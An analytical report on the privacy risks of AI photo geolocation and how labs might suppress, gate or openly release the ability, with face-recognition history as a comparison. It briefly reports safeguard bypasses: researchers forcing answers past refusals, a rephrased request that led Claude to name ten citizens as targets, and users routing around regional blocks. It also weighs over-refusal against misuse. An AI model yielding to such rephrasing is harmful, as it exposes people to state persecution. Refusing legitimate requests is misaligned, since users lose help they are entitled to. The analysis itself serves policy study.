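No model did well on both measures. GPT-5 revealed too much about the location of 83.5% of the photos whose location the annotators wanted withheld, compared with 20.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 4 placed only 10% of all the photos within a kilometre, compared with 29% for GPT-5, so its caution made it less useful. o3 matched the annotators most often, but only 49.7% of the time, and random choice among the three levels would have matched them a third of the time.

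The models seem better at choosing how much to reveal about a photo's location than at following that choice when they answer. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the guidelines and had it pick the right level of detail from a list, it agreed with the annotators 64.7% of the time, compared with 45.3% when it answered the question directly. With three worked examples of similar photos, it also revealed too much 24.9% less often.

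Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, found a similar gap inside four small open-weight models and tried to close it. Just before a model begins its answer, its internal state is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers computed a score

u = (h − h̄) · a

where h̄ is the average state over a set of example photos and a is the direction in which the state tends to shift as photos become more sensitive. If u is high, their system nudges the model's internal state towards vaguer answers. If u is low, it nudges the state towards more detailed ones, and it leaves the cases in between alone. This requires no retraining.

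They compared the method with simpler ones on the same 1,200-photo benchmark. For one of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, the results were:

| Method | Too specific | Too vague |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 43.6% | 9.1% |
| Privacy policy in the prompt | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Internal steering | 30.7% | 10.8% |
| Further training on examples | 13.2% | 22.6% |

Written instructions barely helped this model. Further training worked best overall, but it more than doubled the share of answers that were too vague, and about a third of answers were still at the wrong level of detail.

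A larger problem is that the right answer in these tests depends only on the photo. The annotators could guess what the person who shared a picture would have wanted, but they knew nothing about who was asking. A model that followed their guidelines perfectly would refuse to help a journalist prove that police had beaten protesters in a square. It could also name a well-known bar for a man trying to find his former wife from a photo of her there.

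### How often models refuse

Labs' practice has varied widely. In 2025, Luo and colleagues asked models for the address of each of their Californian photos. GPT-5, o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a usable address for 78% to 85% of the photos. The Claude 4 models gave one for 9% to 24%, depending on the model and settings. Some of those missing answers may reflect uncertainty rather than refusal.

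*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 answered 29% of direct requests for a photo's coordinates. More than 94% of refusals by that model and GPT-5 still described the clues to the location in detail, so they left out little more than the location itself. People can also get around refusals, as the researchers did when they got both models to answer every request.

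Newer Claude models may refuse less often. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models were among the top performers in Bellingcat's October 2026 test, so they can't have refused most of the questions. Bellingcat used different photos and prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that one model's refusal rate doesn't reliably predict its successor's.

### Filtering requests and answers

A lab can also leave the model unchanged and add a separate classifier that checks the user's request, the model's answer or both, and blocks anything in a forbidden category. The lab can update the classifier in response to new kinds of misuse without retraining the main model.

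Classifiers work well for some subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, describes classifiers aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. In the company's tests, they cut the share of hostile prompts that drew a harmful answer from 86% to 4.4%. They also blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased computation by about 24%.

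The content of a question about a photo's location doesn't usually show whether the request is dangerous, as it often does with weapons questions, so a location classifier would have to rely on the photo or on other things the user has said. General safety classifiers may not be designed to detect the problem at all. Luo and colleagues tested Meta's Llama Guard 4 classifier on their photos and found that it consistently labelled the requests safe.

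Anthropic introduced new classifiers in 2026, but they probably don't block photo geolocation. The company's September report opens by mentioning them in connection with both surveillance and conventional weapons, while its conclusion more specifically describes classifiers that "detect and block requests related to weapons development". The report measures the ability to locate photos but doesn't list it among the things the classifiers cover. Anthropic expects the weapons classifiers to be imperfect because the engineering is dual-use, but argues that it is better to start with something and improve it.

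Even a good location filter could do harm by blocking legitimate requests. Suppose a chatbot receives 1 million location requests in a month, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones.

| | Malicious | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 999,900 |
| Blocked | 95 | 9,999 |
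| Answered | 5 | 989,901 |

The filter blocks 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one in 100 blocked requests is malicious. For at least half of the blocked requests to be malicious, the filter could wrongly block no more than about one innocent request in 10,500. Most blocked requests are innocent because misuse is so rare in the example, so a lab would have to estimate how common misuse really is before it could judge a filter.

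The filter can still be worth using despite those numbers. Ten thousand people who can't find out where an old holiday photo was taken have each lost something small, while a woman whose stalker finds her may lose her life. But the 95% rate applies to each photo, and her stalker may have several. If the stalker has ten and the filter judges each independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

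A lab could make false alarms less harmful by having the filter trigger a vaguer answer, so that the 10,000 innocent users would at least learn the city. It could also exempt vetted users, such as rescue teams. It could look at a user's whole history, because someone who uploads 40 photos of the same woman stands out more than someone who uploads one. Checking histories would require the lab to keep and analyse private photos, including those of users who have done nothing wrong.

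### Withdrawing tools

A developer can stop a model from zooming in on photos or searching the web without retraining it. But these tools contribute less than one might expect from how much cropping and enlarging o3 did in Willison's test.

*Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models, some both with and without web search. The models had to identify the places shown in 310 photos, in most cases down to the street or town. The photos came from videos in which people explain step by step how they worked out a location. Search improved scores by a relative average of 6.5%, enough to take a model from 40% to about 43%. On a separate set of questions that asked which country a scene was in, GPT-4o did 13.2% worse with search than without. The researchers concluded that search helps when a photo has enough distinctive clues to look up.

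The strongest models may need tools even less, since Mythos Preview had none in Anthropic's photo test.

Search could matter more for the last step, from a neighbourhood to a front door, which these averages may not capture. But users can crop a photo or look up a street name without the model's help, so removing the tools would mainly slow them down. Everyone else would lose a chatbot that can read small print and check the news. A narrower option would be to switch off search only when someone asks for the location of what looks like a private photo, but that needs a classifier, which would raise the same false alarms.

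### Altering the photo before posting it

The methods described so far depend on the lab, but people can also try to protect their own photos, whichever model a stalker might use. Simple changes give little protection. Luo and colleagues found that when one clue was blurred, the model could often use others, and that random noise helped only when it was strong enough to spoil the picture.

Wang and colleagues published a subtler method in September 2026. A diffusion model, a kind of image generator, rebuilds the photo in small steps. At each step, a second model, GeoCLIP, estimates how well the picture matches a false location, such as the capital of Australia, and the software adjusts the picture to improve the match. Other terms in the calculation keep edges and textures looking natural. Three expert reviewers rated the naturalness of the altered photos above 4.85 out of 5 on average.

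The researchers tested it on photos from Luo and colleagues' collection that showed identifiable people at home.

| Model | Within 1 km, before and after | Within 25 km, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.1% → 2.3% | 59.3% → 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% → 2.3% | 56.8% → 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% → 3.0% | 61.1% → 46.4% |

This method works well for hiding the street where a photo was taken, but poorly for hiding the city. The researchers also offer a stronger version that repaints parts of the scene, such as houses and trees, but GPT-5 still named the right country for 80% of the repainted photos.

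The method takes about two minutes per photo on a high-end gaming graphics card. Wang and colleagues suggest that social media platforms could apply it for their users, but a platform that receives a million photos a day would need about 1,400 of these cards running around the clock. *GeoCloak* (2026) proposes another defence, which alters peripheral clues while trying to preserve the photo's meaning.

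Altering photos has much the same weakness as Clearview's opt-out, because people have to know about the danger and act on it. It doesn't protect pictures that are already online or that a friend posts. When the researchers processed some altered photos to undo the changes, the share that Claude Opus 4.5 placed within a kilometre rose from zero to 13%. The alterations also have to work against future models, because a stalker can save a protected photo and try it on each new one, and the owner can't update the protection on the saved copy.

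## Gating: access for approved users only

Suppression takes an ability away from rescue teams as well as stalkers. Gating keeps it available to some people, but the lab then has to decide whom to approve and how closely to supervise them.

### The choices in a gate

Whoever designs a gate has to settle who may apply, what proof they must give, what they may do with the ability, what records the lab keeps, and who can remove access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) covers all of these in unusual detail. The programme relaxes the company's blocks on cybersecurity work for applicants it has checked. It has three tiers:

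| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

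An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration-testing firm, which clients pay to attack their own systems, needs evidence such as an industry accreditation in its own name. Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. Extortion and election interference remain forbidden in every tier, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

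A gate can cover a whole model or one ability within it. Anthropic gated the whole of Claude Mythos Preview, so outsiders could not use it even for harmless tasks. The verification programme gates only cybersecurity ability. Approved members face fewer blocks on cybersecurity work, but the company's biology safeguards still apply to them.

Gating a whole model is easier to enforce than gating one skill, because outsiders have no chance to trick the model with a clever prompt. But it would be a drastic way to restrict photo geolocation, since the lab would have to keep its best chatbots from the public because of a single skill. If the lab gates only geolocation, the public can still use the model for everything else, but the lab has to rely on classifiers to recognise geolocation requests, and they make mistakes.

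### From GeoSpy to Raven

Graylark Technologies, a Boston company, has closed public access to GeoSpy, a tool it trained on millions of images to work out where photos were taken. Graylark developed GeoSpy for public authorities and launched it in 2024, according to heise online's *Graylark closes public access to AI tool for geolocation*. Before that closure, anyone could open a free account, and a reporter from the news site 404 Media did so in January 2025. In a test quoted by FlowingData, GeoSpy correctly located a photo of a man harassing a woman in a driverless taxi in San Francisco, partly from a hotel sign.

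By then members of the public had been using the tool for months, and some had asked on the company's chat server for help stalking specific women. The founder, Daniel Heinen, pushed back, but Graylark closed public access only after the reporter contacted him for comment, according to 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use*. SlashGear's *What Is GeoSpy AI & How Does It Work?* reports that the company then marketed GeoSpy as "only for law enforcement and government", although other coverage says businesses can buy it too.

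Police were interested in the tool before the change. 404 Media's *LAPD Eyes GeoSpy, an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* reports that an official in the Los Angeles Police Department's Robbery-Homicide division asked for one licence for their own use in October 2024. It also describes a video, shared by the founder, about using the tool in relation to undocumented immigrants in sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with federal deportation officers. 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* later confirmed through internal emails that the department and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office had both bought access.

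Graylark has since renamed the tool Raven and made it more powerful. Cox (2026), in *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses*, reports that police can now use a photo of a room to find the specific home. Heinen demonstrated this with a picture of a washing machine and dryer. Raven picks out distinctive details and looks for other pictures of the same property, so it doesn't need an exact copy of the photo. Its results quoted listings on the rental sites Airbnb and Vrbo, and another demonstration seemed to use photos from Zillow, a property marketplace.

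TechSpot's *Police are using AI to locate homes from a single interior photo* (2026) notes that Raven seems to work only for certain properties. That group is still large, because it could include any flat that a landlord or seller has advertised with photos. Like Clearview, Raven appears to depend on pictures taken from other websites. Zillow told reporters that scraping breaks its terms of use, and Airbnb said it was reviewing the case.

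Heinen argues that traffickers use short-term rentals, so matching a room to a listing can give detectives a lead. Restricting access to approved users keeps that benefit and shuts out the people who asked for help with stalking. The restriction has much the same effect as the consent order that barred Clearview from selling to private customers, but no court imposed it, and Graylark can reopen access at any time. TechSpot mentions no limit on the kinds of case in which police may use Raven and no outside check on their searches.

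### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find software flaws, and *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of the model's restricted release, is consistent with that. But the word "explicitly" does not rule out coding exercises that happened to involve security flaws, and only Anthropic knows how many there were.

Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting software than the earlier Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in a set of software projects and graded the results from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 once, while Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets.

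Anthropic decided not to release the model generally, largely because of these skills. Its safety policy didn't require this, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Instead it gave partners access on terms that limited them to cybersecurity work, then widened access in stages during 2026:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations get Mythos Preview |
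| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries can join once they meet security requirements |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, a version of the successor model Mythos 5 with dual-use cybersecurity work blocked |
| 12 June | Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone on a US government directive |
| 21 August | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code |
| 6 October | Vetted applicants, including individuals, can apply for access to Mythos 5.1 |

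The August step gave customers a scanning service instead of direct access to Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour happens when users can steer a model directly. A customer of the scanning service submits code that it owns and gets back a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but cannot ask Mythos 5 for an attack. Anthropic could therefore offer the benefit to many more organisations without trusting each of them with the model.

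The June shutdown showed that a government can override a lab's decision about who may use its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by disabling the models for every customer. It believed that the government was reacting to a demonstration of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the demonstration had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find. By August it was offering Mythos 5 again.

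### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI has a similar programme. It began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, and later added higher tiers for people who could prove they were defenders.

Under OpenAI's published terms, a business describes its intended work and gets approval for specific users and access keys. Only its own staff may use that access, and only for authorised defensive work. The business must report suspected misuse immediately, and OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. If someone misuses the business's credentials and a third party makes a claim, the business must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limits on its liability.

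That last term gives customers a strong reason to guard their keys, but it is easier for a bank to accept than for a two-person security firm. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to it are exempt. They also have a separate track for defensive work on government systems and other approved infrastructure, which forbids offensive operations.

### What defenders gain

The strongest argument for gating Mythos Preview is that its approved users had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so gating gave defenders time to fix flaws before attackers could use such models to find them.

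Sceptics doubt that the danger was so great. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports their point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests, and that its release caused no catastrophe. If they are right, the head start mattered less than Anthropic thought, although the partners did find real flaws.

A head start would help much less with photo geolocation than with software flaws. Once a company fixes a flaw, the same attack stops working, even for someone who gets a stronger model later. There is no similar fix for photos that people have already posted and strangers have saved. Gating geolocation for a year would protect people during that year, but most of their old photos would be just as revealing afterward. The benefit would have to come from what approved investigators do in the meantime, such as finding trafficking victims,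 and from the stalkers who never get access.

### When the approved user is the abuser

A lab can verify who users are more easily than it can predict what they will do. TechSpot reports that dozens of police officers have been accused of using licence-plate cameras, such as those run by the company Flock, to stalk women. A gate that required only proof of police employment would have admitted all of them.

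State agencies can do far more harm than a single officer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July 2026. All of them used Claude models that anyone in a supported country could sign up for.

In Mali, one consultant who apparently worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a platform for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards across all three national mobile operators. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. The consultant had the check for a court order removed from the part of the platform that writes a dossier on any phone number.

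In China, accounts linked to local police and state security bodies used Claude to write daily reports on dissidents. Claude refused one request for a report on suppressing unrest, but after the user rephrased the request, it named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning. In Iran, two units linked to security agencies used 16 accounts. One of them analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

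Most of this was programming and text analysis, which a gate on photo geolocation wouldn't have stopped. But several operations also tried to locate people. One that appeared to serve the Chinese government used Claude to help locate specific people in Syria while trying to recruit informants against Uyghurs there. A Chinese state security bureau asked for the starting point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

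None of these users had gone through a gate, so the cases can't show how often approved users turn out to be abusers, but they do show who would apply for access. The consultant in Mali might well have been able to get a genuine letter from a government agency, which would have been enough to pass a gate open to "law enforcement and government".

A stricter gate might have refused access. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists possible grounds for refusing an applicant, including the legal environment they work in and the risk that someone could compel access. Anthropic also takes "a more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The objection therefore applies most strongly to gates like Raven's, where official status is the main qualification.

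### Who gets left out, and who gets in anyway

Gates also tend to favour states and large organisations. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview. Those that succeeded reportedly included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new members, so outsiders could not judge whether it had chosen fairly.

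Anthropic started with large organisations because of how many people a major attack could affect, which it estimated at more than 100 million for most of the partners that joined in June. The October changes also let independent researchers apply, but only for the lowest tier. The US government helps review every organisation that applies for the highest tier.

This bias would be harder to justify in a gate for photo geolocation. The biggest software companies have the most code to protect, but many of the people with legitimate reasons to locate photos are outside the police. They include human rights groups, local reporters and families looking for missing relatives, and few of them have compliance staff to fill in the forms.

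Unapproved people can also get through a gate, and the risk grows with the number of approved users. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1% chance each year of having its credentials stolen. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 40%. With 200, it is 87%. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need the most advanced cybersecurity tools.

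Anthropic's threat report describes criminals who stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The verification programme's security rules limit this kind of damage. Until 15 December 2026, members in the lowest tier have to replace their keys at least every seven days, so a thief who stole one key would lose access within a week. After that date, these members can't use long-lived keys at all.

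Users can also evade weaker checks. A group of Russian freelancers building software for attack drones got around Anthropic's regional restrictions by routing their traffic through rented servers. A passport check would have been harder to evade than a check on the connection's location, though people can forge or borrow passports.

The only misuse Anthropic found of its Fable and Mythos models was one case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model. This is some evidence that restricted access and strong safeguards work, but Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

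### Could monitoring and bans replace a gate?

A lab could instead leave an ability open to all users, watch for misuse and ban the accounts responsible. This sometimes works well. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial system to map and profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The project was still in its pilot stage, and the company found no evidence that its later stages had reached real targets.

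The ban in Mali came too late to stop the surveillance. The platform ran on local machines with other AI models, so the consultant lost only Claude's help with design. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that some users had moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards and bans hindered them. Others can open new accounts. One Iranian user spread work on spying tools across free accounts in 16 organisations.

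Bans work best against projects that take a long time, because the lab has many chances to notice someone who has Claude process thousands of posts. A stalker may need only one photo and one answer, and may already know the street by the time a reviewer sees the conversation. Monitoring for photo geolocation could therefore catch a police unit working through every picture of a demonstration, but would often miss a man looking for his former wife.

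Monitoring also requires the lab to keep users' data. Anthropic has required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days, and acknowledges that this "carries real costs". With a gate on photo geolocation, a lab could reserve the closest monitoring for the small group that gets precise answers. Bans would also be more effective, because a banned user who had to show a passport to get access couldn't return with only a new email address.

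### A gate for precise photo location

These cases suggest that a lab could leave ordinary description of photos unrestricted and restrict only precise answers about places that aren't obvious landmarks.

| | Journalist | Police officer | Ordinary user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Published work, or confirmation from a newsroom | An application by the force, naming each officer | None |
| Purpose | Checking where a public event happened | A recorded case, with a judge's approval to search for a home | Any lawful purpose |
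| Most precise answer | The street or square | The address | The city, or the name of a landmark |
| Records | Kept by the newsroom, open to audit | Kept outside the force, open to audit | The product's normal records |
| Who can remove access | The lab, with a right of appeal | The lab or the outside auditor | The lab |

The hardest part for journalists is the records. A log of every photo a reporter has tried to locate could expose an unpublished investigation or a source, and a government might force the lab to hand it over. Anthropic plans to let eligible cybersecurity customers keep their data in cloud storage that they control, and a newsroom could do something similar. A freelancer could ask a press association to hold the records.

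A lab could also offer journalists a narrower service, much as Anthropic sells scan results without direct access to Mythos 5. The reporter would enter a video's claimed location, and the model would rate how well the footage matches it. Fact-checkers often need nothing more, and the service would be much less useful to someone who has no idea where to look. A stalker could still test a list of addresses, so the lab would have to limit the number of attempts and block checks on private homes.

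Police need stricter rules, because they can get hotel registers and arrest people. The force should apply as an institution, rather than through one official asking for a single licence, as happened in Los Angeles. Every search should carry a case number that a supervisor can check. The lab should enforce this on its own servers so that users can't have the check removed, as the operator of the Malian platform did. It should also refuse to locate photos of peaceful protests, and deny access to forces in countries where no independent court supervises the police. These rules would have protected the woman who photographed the police from her hotel window, at least from officers using this product.

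Ordinary users lose the most, because someone who wants to find the house in a late grandmother's photo would get only the name of the town, and could perhaps ask a local archive or a journalist for help. Even the town can be too much to reveal, so the lab could give only the country when a photo appears to show someone's home. The model would sometimes misjudge whether a photo shows a home.

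## Open release and the argument that someone else will do it anyway

Under open release, anyone can ask where a photo was taken and get the best answer the model has, whether they are trying to find the house in a late grandmother's holiday photo or stalking someone. People who favour open release point to the many users with good reasons to ask. They often add that restricting one model is pointless because another company will soon offer the same ability.

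### What users gain

Investigators can check a video said to show an air strike on a particular town by matching its hills, towers and roads with satellite images. If nobody has named the town, they may spend most of their time working out where to look, and models help most with that step. In Bellingcat's October 2026 test, Postma and Ramalho found that, under certain conditions, the best models could narrow down a location faster than a person. Bellingcat is also developing its own tools for AI agents, which did well in early trials. Willison (2025) quotes Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, who compared the change to swapping a hand whisk for an electric one. The job is the same but quicker, and someone still has to check the result.

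A fast but unreliable guess can save an expert time even if the expert has to check it. Suppose an expert needs six hours to locate a photo alone, and a model is right half the time. If the expert takes half an hour to check the model's guess and starts from scratch whenever it is wrong, the average falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.5 hours. Skipping the check would save more time, but the expert would publish the wrong place for half the photos, which would ruin a group like Bellingcat, whose reputation depends on accuracy.

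Journalists already use simpler open tools for this work. DW Innovation's *Geolocation Tool SPOT* describes a free service that searches OpenStreetMap, a public map, for combinations of features, such as a church within 100 metres of a building with at least ten storeys. The user has to work out what the photo shows, whereas a vision-language model can do that too.

Investigators who rely on a company's chatbot can lose it without warning. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it stopped offering older models such as o4-mini-high. It brought GPT-4o back after complaints, but GIJN reported that the models that had done best in Bellingcat's location tests were still unavailable. OpenAI probably didn't withdraw them to restrict geolocation. If they had been open-weight, researchers could have kept their own copies and run them on a newsroom's computers, without sending a source's photo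 to an AI company.

The evidence for disaster response is thinner. *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (2026) explains that existing software for finding place names in text works better for wealthy and Western countries, which can make people in poorer places less visible to aid organisations. The paper investigates whether language models could narrow that gap, but it deals with text rather than photos. Locating photos might help in a similar way, since a picture of a flooded street is little use to a rescue crew that doesn't know which street it is. But the crew would need a precise location, and models still often miss by many kilometres.

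Everyday uses are easier to demonstrate. KQED's *Stanford Students Develop AI That Can Pinpoint Your Photo Locations* mentions identifying relatives' old snapshots, surveying a region for invasive plants and finding roads that need repair. A traveller who liked a place in Italy could also look for somewhere similar in another country.

Open access also lets people learn what their photos reveal. Jay Stanley, a privacy analyst at the ACLU, told KQED that people used to be able to protect themselves by removing the GPS tag from a photo, but that this may no longer work. People can see why by trying a chatbot on a few of their own pictures. If only intelligence services could locate photos without the tag, people would keep posting the view from their balconies, believing that deleting the tag was enough. But people learn this too late to protect photos already online, and they could learn much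 of it from a model that named only the city.

### The argument in premises

The claim that withholding is pointless is a substitution argument:

1. Other developers can build the ability.
2. At least one of them will release it.
3. People who would have misused the first lab's version will then use the other one and do just as much harm.
4. Until then, withholding deprives everyone else of the benefits.
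5. So withholding costs benefits and prevents no harm.

Most discussion is about the first two premises, but the conclusion depends just as much on the third and on timing. Suppose releasing the ability would cause an amount of harm h each year. If the lab withholds it, a rival releases a version after T years, and a fraction r of the yearly harm then happens anyway. Over H years, withholding prevents

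h · [T + (1 − r)(H − T)]

Withholding a model prevents no harm only if a rival's version is available immediately (T = 0) and does as much harm (r = 1). If the rival takes two years and its version does 80% as much harm, withholding prevents 3.6 years' worth of harm over a decade. The lost benefits can be calculated similarly, so a delay is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents outweighs them, or if people use the time to prepare.

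The argument also doesn't determine whether a lab is responsible for what it releases. Facebook could not have escaped liability under Illinois law by showing that another company would have computed the same face templates.

### How Google and Facebook held back

Face search is a good test because a senior executive predicted the outcome in public. ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms* reports that in 2010 Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, said the company was holding back face recognition after criticism of how it had launched other products. The following March, Hartmut Neven, who ran Google's image recognition work, described an app that would identify only people who had agreed to it. CNN's *Google making app that would identify people's faces* (2011) reports that he also discussed a version without that limit, which would match a face with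 public photos on sites such as Facebook and Flickr, and said of it, "That we could do today."

Neven said such projects had often stalled inside Google because of concern about how privacy advocates would react. He said an established company had to be more careful than "a little startup that has nothing to lose". He also said women had told him they feared that a man could photograph them in a bar and find their address.

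In May 2011 Schmidt, by then executive chairman, said Google was unlikely to build a database of faces. "Some company, by the way, is going to cross that line," he added, according to Newser's *Google* (2011). Later that month he said of face recognition, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it." Simpson's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* (2011) was sceptical, because within two months Google had bought Pittsburgh Pattern Recognition, a face recognition company. But the purchase may have made Google's restraint more effective, if it kept the company's software from less cautious buyers.

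Facebook had a working face recognition prototype by early 2017. *The technology Facebook and Google didn't dare release* describes an engineer, Tommer Leyvand, in a meeting with a smartphone strapped to the brim of his baseball cap. He turned to a man across the table, and two seconds later a robotic voice said the man's name. The tool could have helped people with poor sight or face blindness, but Facebook already faced the Illinois lawsuit over photo tagging and did not release it. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that Facebook could wait until another company released such a tool first.

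### Clearview and PimEyes

Schmidt was right. Hornyak reports that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had begun using Clearview by early 2020, according to the company's own count. Lawsuits later ended private customers' access to Clearview, but those customers could use PimEyes, a face search website that two hackers in Poland had built.

PimEyes lets anyone upload a photo of a face and search for other pictures of that person. Kashmir Hill, the reporter who exposed Clearview, demonstrated it at Harvard in 2023 with a photo of herself. Harvard Gazette's *How facial recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023) reports that it returned more than a dozen other pictures, all of her, with links to where they had appeared. This was an easy test, because a well-known journalist has more photos online than most people. A year later, two Harvard students connected Meta's camera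 glasses to face search engines including PimEyes, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses*. The result was close to Leyvand's hat, and it used products anyone could buy.

The large companies did not rush to follow. Allyn reported in *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines* that most observers expected them to do so eventually. Those observers pointed to chatbots, which big firms had kept in their laboratories until OpenAI released ChatGPT. But Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought the firms' refusal to enter such a profitable market showed how harmful the technology was, and he wanted lawmakers to consider banning it.

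### Meta's plans for its glasses

Meta may still prove the observers right. *Meta Reportedly Eyeing Facial Recognition for Smart Glasses* (Carey, 2026) describes an internal memo from May 2025 that proposed launching face recognition in the company's glasses "during a dynamic political environment", when groups likely to attack the feature would be busy with other issues. Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy* recounts that Meta responded to such reports by saying that its competitors offered this kind of product and it did not. If Meta does launch one, it could justify the decision by pointing to those competitors.

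WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed in June 2026 that Meta had already put code for a face-recognition feature called NameTag into the phone app for its smart glasses. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times, according to Digital Trends' *Meta accused of preparing facial recognition features for AI smart glasses*. NameTag would compute a template for a face in front of the camera, compare it with templates stored on the wearer's phone and alert the wearer to a match. Horne (2026) noted in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that Meta had not switched the feature on. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* that Meta removed the code the day after WIRED's report but denied that the timing was related.

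A month later Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, confirmed that the company was still exploring the idea. *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes him as saying that blind users most often ask to know who is in the room. Veterans with brain injuries had asked for reminders of who they were talking to. Bosworth said that these users wanted to recognise people they knew, and that Meta was not planning a central database of faces.

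A feature limited to the wearer's acquaintances would be much less dangerous than PimEyes, because it couldn't name a stranger on a train. But Constantin reports that the code Meta removed also stored unrecognised faces on the phone. A later version could use them to tell a wearer that he had seen a particular woman before, and where.

### What the delay bought

Almost nine years passed between Schmidt's prediction and the exposure of Clearview. Google's restraint doesn't explain all of that delay, because the technology was still weak at first. Schmidt told an audience in Minnesota that Google's system had a 50% chance of naming someone photographed from the front if at least 13 pictures of them were online, according to the Star Tribune. A startup with that system would have had a poor product. But by the time of Facebook's prototype, the technology worked well enough to impress the people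 in the room, so restraint probably explains more of the delay after 2017 than before it.

For most of that time, a man who photographed a woman in a bar could not easily get her name from the picture. That protected many people. The delay also hurt some people, including blind people who wanted to know who was in the room.

Legislators made little use of the time. Illinois and Texas had passed their biometric laws before Schmidt spoke, and the EU's ban on scraping faces came into force five years after Clearview's exposure. One reason may be that the companies kept their work private, so the public had little to argue about. Facebook had already had a prototype for four years when, according to IAPP, Bosworth told an internal meeting in 2021 that wide access to face recognition was "a debate we need to have with the public".

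The strongest limits on Meta came from settlements over products it had released. According to Gizmodo's *Concerns Over Meta's Smart Glasses Have Reached the U.S. Senate* (2026), Meta agreed in 2019, as part of a $5 billion settlement with the FTC, to get users' express consent before using face recognition on them. The Illinois and Texas settlements over photo tagging made the risks of a new launch clearer. Senators also wrote to Meta about the glasses before any launch. They asked whether people caught on camera could have their biometric data deleted, according to *Wyden, Merkley Demand Transparency from Meta on Facial Recognition Technology*, from Senator Merkley's office.

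If Google had released a face search app in 2011 that named only people who had agreed to be identified, the public would have had something to debate. But the app wouldn't have kept Clearview out of the market, because police mostly want to identify people who have not agreed.

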